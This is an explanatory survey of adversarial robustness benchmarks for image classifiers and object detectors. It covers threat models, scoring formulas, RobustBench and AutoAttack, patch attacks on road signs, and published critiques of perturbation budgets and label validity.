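# Adversarial robustness benchmarks in computer vision and how their design shapes the results

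## What a robustness benchmark measures and what it is made of

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a shared test that measures how often a computer vision model still gives the right answer when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and defences, and the results matter to anyone who relies on a camera to read road signs or check faces. The main result is usually a single percentage, which depends on both the model and a handful of decisions the benchmark's designers made.

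Most benchmarks cover one of two tasks. In image classification, the model takes an image as a grid of numbers (three per pixel, for red, green and blue) and returns one label, such as "banana", from a fixed list. In object detection, the model returns a list of objects, each with a box around it, a label and a confidence score. The user sets a confidence threshold and ignores detections below it. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps enough with the true one. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

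### Small changes and visible patches

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class, and found a nearly invisible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

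Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter using only a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input number by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. A colour photograph 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers, so the total change can be large even though no number moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise has much less effect because it raises the sum about as often as it lowers it, so most of it cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

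The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed under a chosen measure of distance. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8.

The other kind of adversarial example is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern, printed or digital, that covers one region of the image and can look like anything. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. Before they added the sticker, a standard classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence; afterwards, it labelled it "toaster" with 99%. Because the attacker needs access only to the scene, not to the image file, patches dominate the research on road signs and other physical objects.

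### What the attacker knows and wants

A benchmark has to state its threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, which includes little or nothing beyond the ability to submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the cases in between "gray-box". A black-box attacker can also build an attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, on the old security principle that a defence should not depend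 on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

Benchmarks also differ in what counts as a successful attack. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, which is harder to get. With object detectors, the attacker may try to hide a real object or make the model report one that isn't there. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), a collection of photographed patches, uses the second kind of attack, which a test that counts only missed objects would not register.

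Attacks also differ in how many images one pattern has to fool. An attacker can compute a new alteration for each image, one for every image of a class (all stop signs, say), or one for all images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports patterns of the last kind that moved no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of about 250, yet changed the labels of more than 90% of unseen photographs on two of the six networks tested. A pattern computed on one network, VGG-19, changed 78% of that network's labels and between 54% and 74% on the five others, so it also worked as a black-box attack.

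An alteration tailored to a single image is a stronger attack than a sticker designed to work on all stop signs. The sticker is more plausible, because an attacker cannot print a new one for each photograph a passing car takes. Both are reasonable to test, but their results should be reported in separate columns.

### The score as a formula

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the benchmark's attack. In the ideal version, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, an image counts only if the model gets it right under every allowed alteration. For a model $f$ and $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

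$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_i(x_i,\delta))=y_i\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed alterations, $\delta$ is one of them, and $T_i$ is the transform that places the alteration in image $i$. The bracket is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum takes the worst case, so an image scores 0 if any $\delta$ in $S$ makes the model answer wrongly. The sum averages these scores over the images. With no alteration, the same formula gives clean accuracy.

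For small changes spread over the whole image, the transform is plain addition, $T_i(x_i,\delta)=x_i+\delta$, with every entry of $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For a patch $p$ it has more to do. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of patched road signs, write it as

$$T_i(x_i,p)=g_i(M)\odot g_i(r_i(p))+\big(1-g_i(M)\big)\odot x_i$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The relighting transform $r_i$ adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the light in photograph $i$. The geometric transform $g_i$ then shifts, scales, rotates or tilts both the patch and the mask to fit the surface. The first term contains the patch and the second the rest of the photograph.

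If one pattern must serve a whole class, the minimum moves outside the sum:

$$\min_{p\in S}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_i(x_i,p))=y_i\big]$$

This score is never lower than the score with a separate worst-case patch for each image, because a single patch $p$ chosen for all the images together can't damage any image more than that image's own worst patch does.

So a designer chooses the images $x_i$, the allowed change $S$, the transform $T_i$, the procedure for searching for the minimum, and the rule for scoring an answer as correct.

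### What a benchmark can only approximate

The allowed change and the scoring rule are definitions, so they can be badly chosen but not inaccurate. The images are a sample and have the usual problems of samples. The search and the transform are more troublesome because each is a substitute for something the designer cannot compute or reproduce.

Croce and colleagues note that an exact search for the minimum is intractable in general, and computationally hard even for networks with a single layer. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, so benchmarks use an optimiser instead. The common method, projected gradient descent, computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels a step in the direction that increases the error, pulls the result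 back inside the budget, and repeats. Any failure it finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have stopped too early. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak search makes a model look safer than it is. A strong search includes adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test.

The same search also serves as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a game between two optimisers:

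$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner optimisation searches for the $\delta$ that maximises the model's error $L$, and the outer one adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it. The set $S$ plays the same role here as in the score, so a model can be trained on exactly the kind of change that a benchmark allows. The gains are large but partial. In the early experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. NIST lists the method among the most promising defences and notes that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

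A physical patch has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues observed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial examples made for one fixed view often stop working when the angle changes slightly. Their remedy was expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker applies a new batch of random rotations, scalings, brightness changes and other transforms to the current pattern, then adjusts the pattern to work better on average across the batch. Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker this way, averaging over photographs and positions as well.

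Athalye and colleagues used EOT to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. These are only two objects, but they show that a pattern optimised in software can still fool a classifier after it is printed and photographed. To achieve this, the random transforms had to include camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors. The researchers approximated the range of physical conditions because, they say, capturing it exactly would require a perfect model of the physics.

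A benchmark's transform is also an approximation of what a real attacker can do. Suppose it pastes a patch at full brightness onto a sign photographed at dusk, or lets the search pick the most favourable camera angle when a real attacker couldn't control the angle. The search then has options that no attacker has, and the model looks more vulnerable than it would be in use. A transform can also err the other way, for example by blurring patches more than a real camera would, which makes the model look more robust than it would be. A low score can therefore result from a fragile model or from a transform that gives the attacker unrealistic options, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

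### Scoring the same ten photographs

Detection benchmarks rarely report robust accuracy. They use three other measures.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real objects that a detector misses or mislabels. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects that the detector gets wrong under attack, counting only those it got right without the attack. Both depend on the confidence and overlap thresholds the designer sets.

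Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall across confidence thresholds. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. The widely used COCO benchmark also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, as *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) explains.

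An invented example shows how much one decision can change these numbers. Ten photographs each contain one stop sign, and a detector finds nine of them. The first benchmark computes one adversarial patch for all ten signs and pastes it on at full brightness. The second adds only a relighting transform, which dims the patch where the photograph is dim. The third keeps the relighting and runs the search for the patch ten times longer.

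| Benchmark | Signs found | Robust accuracy | FNR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9 of 10 | (clean) 90% | 10% | n/a |
| Patch at full brightness | 2 of 10 | 20% | 80% | 7 of 9 = 78% |
| Patch relit | 6 of 10 | 60% | 40% | 3 of 9 = 33% |
| Patch relit, longer search | 4 of 10 | 40% | 60% | 5 of 9 = 56% |

The detector is the same in every row, but relighting alone raises its result from 20% to 60%, and a longer search reverses half of that gain. ASR and FNR also differ within a row, because the sign that the detector missed from the start counts towards FNR but not ASR. The mAP can't be calculated from this table because it requires the confidence scores.

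Under the worst-case rule, an image scores 0 whether one allowed alteration in a million breaks the model or nearly all of them do. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that this favours defences that protect a few images completely over defences that protect every image partly. The objection is fair if the concern is alterations that occur by chance, but an attacker who can search needs to find only one that works.

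### Three meanings of "synthetic"

Researchers call a benchmark synthetic when some part of it is computer-made, and they don't always mean the same part.

The synthetic part of a benchmark may be the target object, such as a clean drawing of a stop sign pasted onto a photograph of a street. It may be only the alteration, as when software draws a patch onto a real sign in a real photograph. Every test of small pixel changes on photographs is synthetic in this weaker sense, but this is not considered a problem because the attacker in those tests is assumed to edit pixels. The whole scene may also be synthetic, with a simulator generating the road, sign, patch and light.

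Each version has a different limitation. A drawn sign lacks the dirt, fading and shadows of a real one. A digital patch on a photograph keeps all of those, but the transform has to make it look like a printed patch, and the camera position can't change. A simulator can put the camera anywhere, but its scenes may not look much like real ones. *AdvScene* (2026) tries to avoid these limitations by reconstructing real places from photographs and then moving the camera through them, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three meanings.

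The alternative to all of these is to print the patch, or show it on a screen, and point a camera at it. This is slow and expensive. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that researchers often skip this step and so miss how much less effective a patch becomes in the physical world.

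## Standard leaderboards: the images and the size of the allowed change

In the best-known robustness leaderboard, the attacker edits the pixels of an existing photograph directly, without a printer or camera. The transform only adds the attacker's change to the pixel values, so it can't be unrealistic. The designer still has to choose the photographs and how much an attacker may change them.

### RobustBench

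RobustBench ranks image classifiers on three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and its images are 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger images, which classifiers commonly process at 224 pixels square.

The leaderboard measures the size of a change by L∞ or L2 distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$, where $\delta_j$ is the change to the $j$th number. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues set the L∞ limit at 8/255 for both CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 limit at 0.5 for CIFAR. They rank models separately on common corruptions, where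 there is no attacker and accuracy is averaged over types and severities of image damage.

A classifier has to meet three conditions to enter. Its output must generally respond to small changes in the input, so that an attacker can compute which way to change each pixel. It must always give the same answer for the same image. And it must not run its own optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The rules keep the scores comparable, but they also keep randomised defences, some of which may be good, off the leaderboard.

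The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. If someone finds another attack that lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard records the lower figure as the "best known" robust accuracy and uses it to rank the model.

This rule decides first place on CIFAR-10. As of April 2026, the leader is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a trained network by blocking small variations around each feature's average value. Applied to the leading network, this raises the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the blocking lowers it to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust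 models lose, uses only AutoAttack scores and therefore lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust model.

The table gives the top results on four tracks. The CIFAR L∞ rows are best known scores from RobustBench, and the other two are AutoAttack scores from Bunzel. Those two may also be too high, because both belong to MeanSparse models, whose scores fell by more than two points under adapted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

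| Track | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) |

On the CIFAR-10 track, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best model of early 2021 reaches 66.56%. Progress has since slowed. Every model in the top ten dates from 2023 or 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first.

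The leaderboard also leaves out some results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with L∞ changes, well above the ImageNet score in the table, using a network with a billion parameters and a billion training images.

### What 8/255 allows on a small image

A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of them by about 3% of its full range. If the attacker uses the whole allowance everywhere, the L2 size of the change is

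$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the L2 track's budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.5 moves each number by only about 2.3/255. (The attacker could also spend it all in one place and move a single colour value by half its range.) So the 87% on the L2 track and the 74% on the L∞ track are answers to tests of quite different severity, even though the photographs are the same.

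The severity of a budget also depends on resolution, so a budget is hard to interpret without the image size. A 224×224 ImageNet image contains 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack's effect grows with the number of inputs. If the weights have the same average size, a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet shifts the output about 25 times as far as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The factor of 25 is only illustrative, since a network for larger images may well have smaller weights.

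Small images pose a different problem for human viewers. Suppose a horse's leg differs from the grass behind it by 16 brightness levels. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase the edge by darkening the lighter side by 8 levels and lightening the darker side by 8. This is true at any resolution, but in an image 32 pixels wide, the leg may be two or three pixels wide, and little other detail shows that it was a leg.

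The score also falls steeply as the allowed change grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for adversarially trained networks of one small design. Their robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

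Croce and colleagues took their limits, including 8/255, from earlier work, where researchers intended them to be small enough that no allowed change would alter what the image shows. The exact value of 8/255 is not derived mathematically. Two groups of critics think it is too large, for different reasons.

### Attacks that a simple detector can spot

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that software can detect changes of 8/255 so easily that attacks of this size would rarely succeed in practice. They attacked an ordinarily trained classifier and checked whether a separate program could tell the attacked images from clean ones.

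Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness and gives the strength of each. An attack that looks like faint random speckle can leave a regular trace in those strengths, which a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, learns to recognise. The simpler version of the detector uses only the image, and a second version also uses the classifier's internal activity.

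The researchers measured the share of images on which the attack fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the classifier every time, but the image-only detector caught every attack. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, also fooled it every time, but DeepFool escaped the detector on 53% of images and Carlini-Wagner on 43%.

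They repeated the AutoAttack test on ImageNet pictures shrunk to three sizes. These are the shares that escaped the image-only detector:

| Budget | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 27.3% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| 2/255 | 45.7% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| 1/255 | 48.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% |

At 8/255, resolution has a large effect, and the detector catches almost every attack at 128 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues conclude from this that results on tiny images may not carry over to practical vision systems. But the effect is weaker at 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and almost disappears at 2/255. At 1/255, the detector misses about half the attacks, which is no better than chance.

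Even with these smaller budgets, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on at least 98% of images in every cell of the table. An attacker therefore didn't need a budget of 8/255 and could have evaded the image-only detector by using a smaller one. The version of the detector that uses the classifier's internal activity was harder to evade, and missed only about 6% of attacks at 1/255.

The detector also raises false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If there were equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as their figures suggest, the scores imply that the image-only detector flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and about a third of clean ImageNet images at 128 pixels. Few real systems could reject that much of their normal input.

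A more basic reply is that detectability and worst-case accuracy are different questions. Adding a detector creates a new system, and a fair test of that system needs an attacker who knows about the detector. In these experiments, AutoAttack searched for changes that fooled the classifier, without accounting for the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that gets past both. RobustBench describes adaptive attacks as necessary for evaluating robustness in general, but restricts its entries so that a standard attack is usually enough.

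The criticism is stronger for a classifier that is already robust. Adversarial training makes small changes less effective, so a detector that forced attackers down from 8/255 to 2/255 might prevent many failures. Lorenz and colleagues used a classifier without adversarial training, so their experiment doesn't show how much a detector would add to the models on the leaderboard.

### Images that no longer show what their label says

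The second criticism is harder to address within the benchmark. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into one that people would call a deer, a model that labels it "deer" is correct, but the benchmark still counts that label as an error.

Bartoldson and colleagues came to this problem while asking why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled so far below 100%. They trained hundreds of networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the networks' error:

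$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $L$ is a training loss that mixes performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the generated images are. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving $E$. Even with perfectly realistic training images, $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

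The researchers also estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top graphics processors of the time. This is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe could change the estimate. The remaining 10% or so needed an explanation, and the researchers suspected the test images.

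The researchers then examined the failures of their best network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the clean versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, also labelled the attacked versions. On average, the people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

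The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label, because the attack had in effect changed the image to show a different animal or vehicle. The rest had become too ambiguous.

If a share $q$ of the attacked images no longer shows the labelled object, a model that correctly classifies what each image shows can score at most $1-q$, apart from lucky guesses. With 727 invalid images in 10,000, that limit is 92.73%. A model could score higher only by ignoring real changes in the picture, such as by answering "horse" when it now looks like a deer. The benchmark rewards such answers, though it's doubtful that anyone should want them.

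The 727 invalid images explain part of the present gap, as they make up about 28% of the network's failures. In the other 1,902 failures, the original object was still recognisable. Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Removing the invalid images makes the accuracy scale easier to interpret but hardly changes the gap between the network and people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46% on the full set and 96.46% on the valid images, assuming that the three people would also have been right on every image the network got right. The network's accuracy is about 17 points lower in both cases.

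The human figures come from only three people, all from the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 easier images. The researchers also point out that the attack targeted the network, so the figures don't measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool humans.

It would also be difficult to fix the benchmark permanently by deleting a list of 727 images, because AutoAttack makes a new set of altered images for each model. A picture of a horse may end up looking like a deer when the attack targets one network but still look like a horse when it targets another. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones do. If that holds here, the share of invalid images may grow as models improve, which would lower the ceiling. A better definition of the allowed change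 would have to account for what the picture still shows, which is much harder to compute than a maximum pixel difference.

### The cost in clean accuracy depends on the comparison

Robust models also make more mistakes than ordinary models on unaltered photographs. The leaderboard shows each model's clean accuracy, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with several kinds of ordinary model. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

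| Track | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or related design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the apparent loss of accuracy from robustness halves when robust models are compared with the median ordinary model instead of the best one. Ordinary models there range in accuracy from 38.1% to 91.0%. Using the best ordinary model available in the same year makes almost no difference on any track, because the record-setting models appeared early and no later model had surpassed them.

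The choice of comparison model can even change the sign of the accuracy difference. The top L2 model on CIFAR-10 has 95.51% clean accuracy, which is 3.99 points below the best ordinary model and 0.17 points above the one that Bunzel matched to its design. The second comparison is weak because no one had published an ordinary result for the exact design, a WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used a related network, WideResNet-40-8. More than half of the design-matched comparisons rely on such substitutes. The last column excludes these comparisons, which leaves only ten models for CIFAR-100.

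The right column to use depends on the reader's purpose. For someone choosing a classifier for a product, the relevant loss is the difference from the best ordinary model they could have used. Someone studying adversarial training needs to compare the same design trained both ways. The last column comes closest to this, but it is only an approximation because the ordinary results come from other projects with their own training recipes. The ranking of the tracks varies less across columns than the size of the gaps does. CIFAR-100 shows the largest loss in every column, and the CIFAR-10 L2 track shows the smallest.

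### Average failures instead of the worst one

All these scores use the worst case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure how often a model stays right under random changes. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, their score is the probability

$$PR(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise of size up to $\gamma$. They average this over the test images that the model classified correctly to begin with. The benchmark covers 229 models on seven datasets.

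Scores under random noise and under deliberate attack can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network kept 97.64% of its correct answers under random noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) but scored 0% under AutoAttack. Almost all such small changes leave the network's correct answers intact, but an attacker can still find one that causes an error for every image.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise, usually more than training on random noise does. They say this improvement comes "for free" and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes. This conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the images that each model gets wrong before any noise is added, and adversarial training increases the number of those images. The last two columns below give a rough estimate of how often each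 network is right over the whole test set, calculated by multiplying its noise score by its clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, initially correct images | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | about 93% | about 45% |
| On random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | about 93% | about 66% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | about 84% | about 80% |

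With weak noise, the adversarially trained network drops from first place to last when all the images count. With noise four times as strong, it comes first on either calculation. Zhang and colleagues chose their rule so that a model wouldn't get credit for sticking to a wrong answer. But counting initial mistakes as failures also avoids this, and it is closer to what a user would experience. By these numbers, ordinary training is better for a camera with mild sensor noise and no attacker, though the ordinary network is useless against an attacker.

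### Robust models and human judgement

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether robust models see more as people do, and found that the resemblance is limited. One reason to expect a resemblance is that people don't notice the small changes that fool ordinary networks. There is also some evidence for it in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, where the robust network and most of the people misread some images in the same way.

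One study took four robust ImageNet classifiers, with AutoAttack scores between 42.2% and 62.3% at an allowed change of 4/255, and created pictures on which they disagree. Each picture was made for two of the classifiers, which were given different targets, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". An image generator trained on ImageNet produced candidate pictures, and a search procedure adjusted the generator's inputs until each classifier gave a high probability to its own target. This produced 1,008 pictures of vaguely object-like things. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

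Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of judgements about pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not simply guessing.

That near-50% result is less damning than it looks, because the average over all four models has to be 50%. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown one model agreeing with people much more often than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a model that did match human judgement reached about 86% agreement. None of the real models stood out in this way, even on the pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

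Seventeen other robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard provide a better comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So these models share something with human vision, but the gap is considerable. It could be smaller on everyday photographs, because these pictures came from a search for disagreement between models.

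Among those 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness and agreement with people. Adversarial training aims to keep a model's answer fixed within a small distance of each training photograph, here 4/255 per colour value. The generated pictures lie outside that distance, so the training does not directly guide how the model classifies them.

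## How hard the benchmark searches for a failure

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and for most models nobody knows how far it lies above the true value.

One classifier of handwritten digits is a rare case in which the true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested it on MNIST's 10,000 test images, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 of its full range. The classifier is mathematically proven to stay right on at least 93.32% of the images under every allowed change. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, but Croce and Hein's attack lowered this to 93.96%. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, a gap of 64 images, and the developers' figure was at least 2.4 points too high.

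In 2020, classifiers with proofs of robustness were not competitive with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. Benchmarks therefore usually have only the upper bound on robust accuracy that attacks provide.

### Two ways for projected gradient descent to stall

For L∞ budgets, the update that projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats is:

$$x_{k+1}=P\big(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y))\big)$$

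Here the gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the model's error $L$ responds to a small change in each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ brings the result back within the budget.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stops there. If the gradient is exactly zero, the value doesn't move. When that happens across the whole image, the attack returns the original image, and the benchmark counts it as robust.

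Croce and Hein identified two common reasons for PGD to fail, one of which is its fixed step size. With most fixed steps, progress levels off after a few updates, so a longer run adds little. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best image so far. The user chooses only the number of updates.

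An attack that follows the gradient can also fail because of the usual measure of error, cross-entropy. This is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, computed from a raw score for each class. If the correct class scores 10 and the other two score 7 and 4, its probability is about 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the model's answer unchanged, but the probability is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes exactly zero, so a model can defeat the attack just by having large scores.

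Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Both sets of scores in the example give −0.5 because the factor of 100 cancels.

### AutoAttack's four searches

AutoAttack runs these four attacks, always with the same settings:

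- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes 100 updates and accepts any wrong answer.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the ratio loss aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It submits up to 5,000 randomly altered versions of the image, building on the changes that help.

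An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with perturbation budgets of about 8/255. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
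|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Very large scores | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

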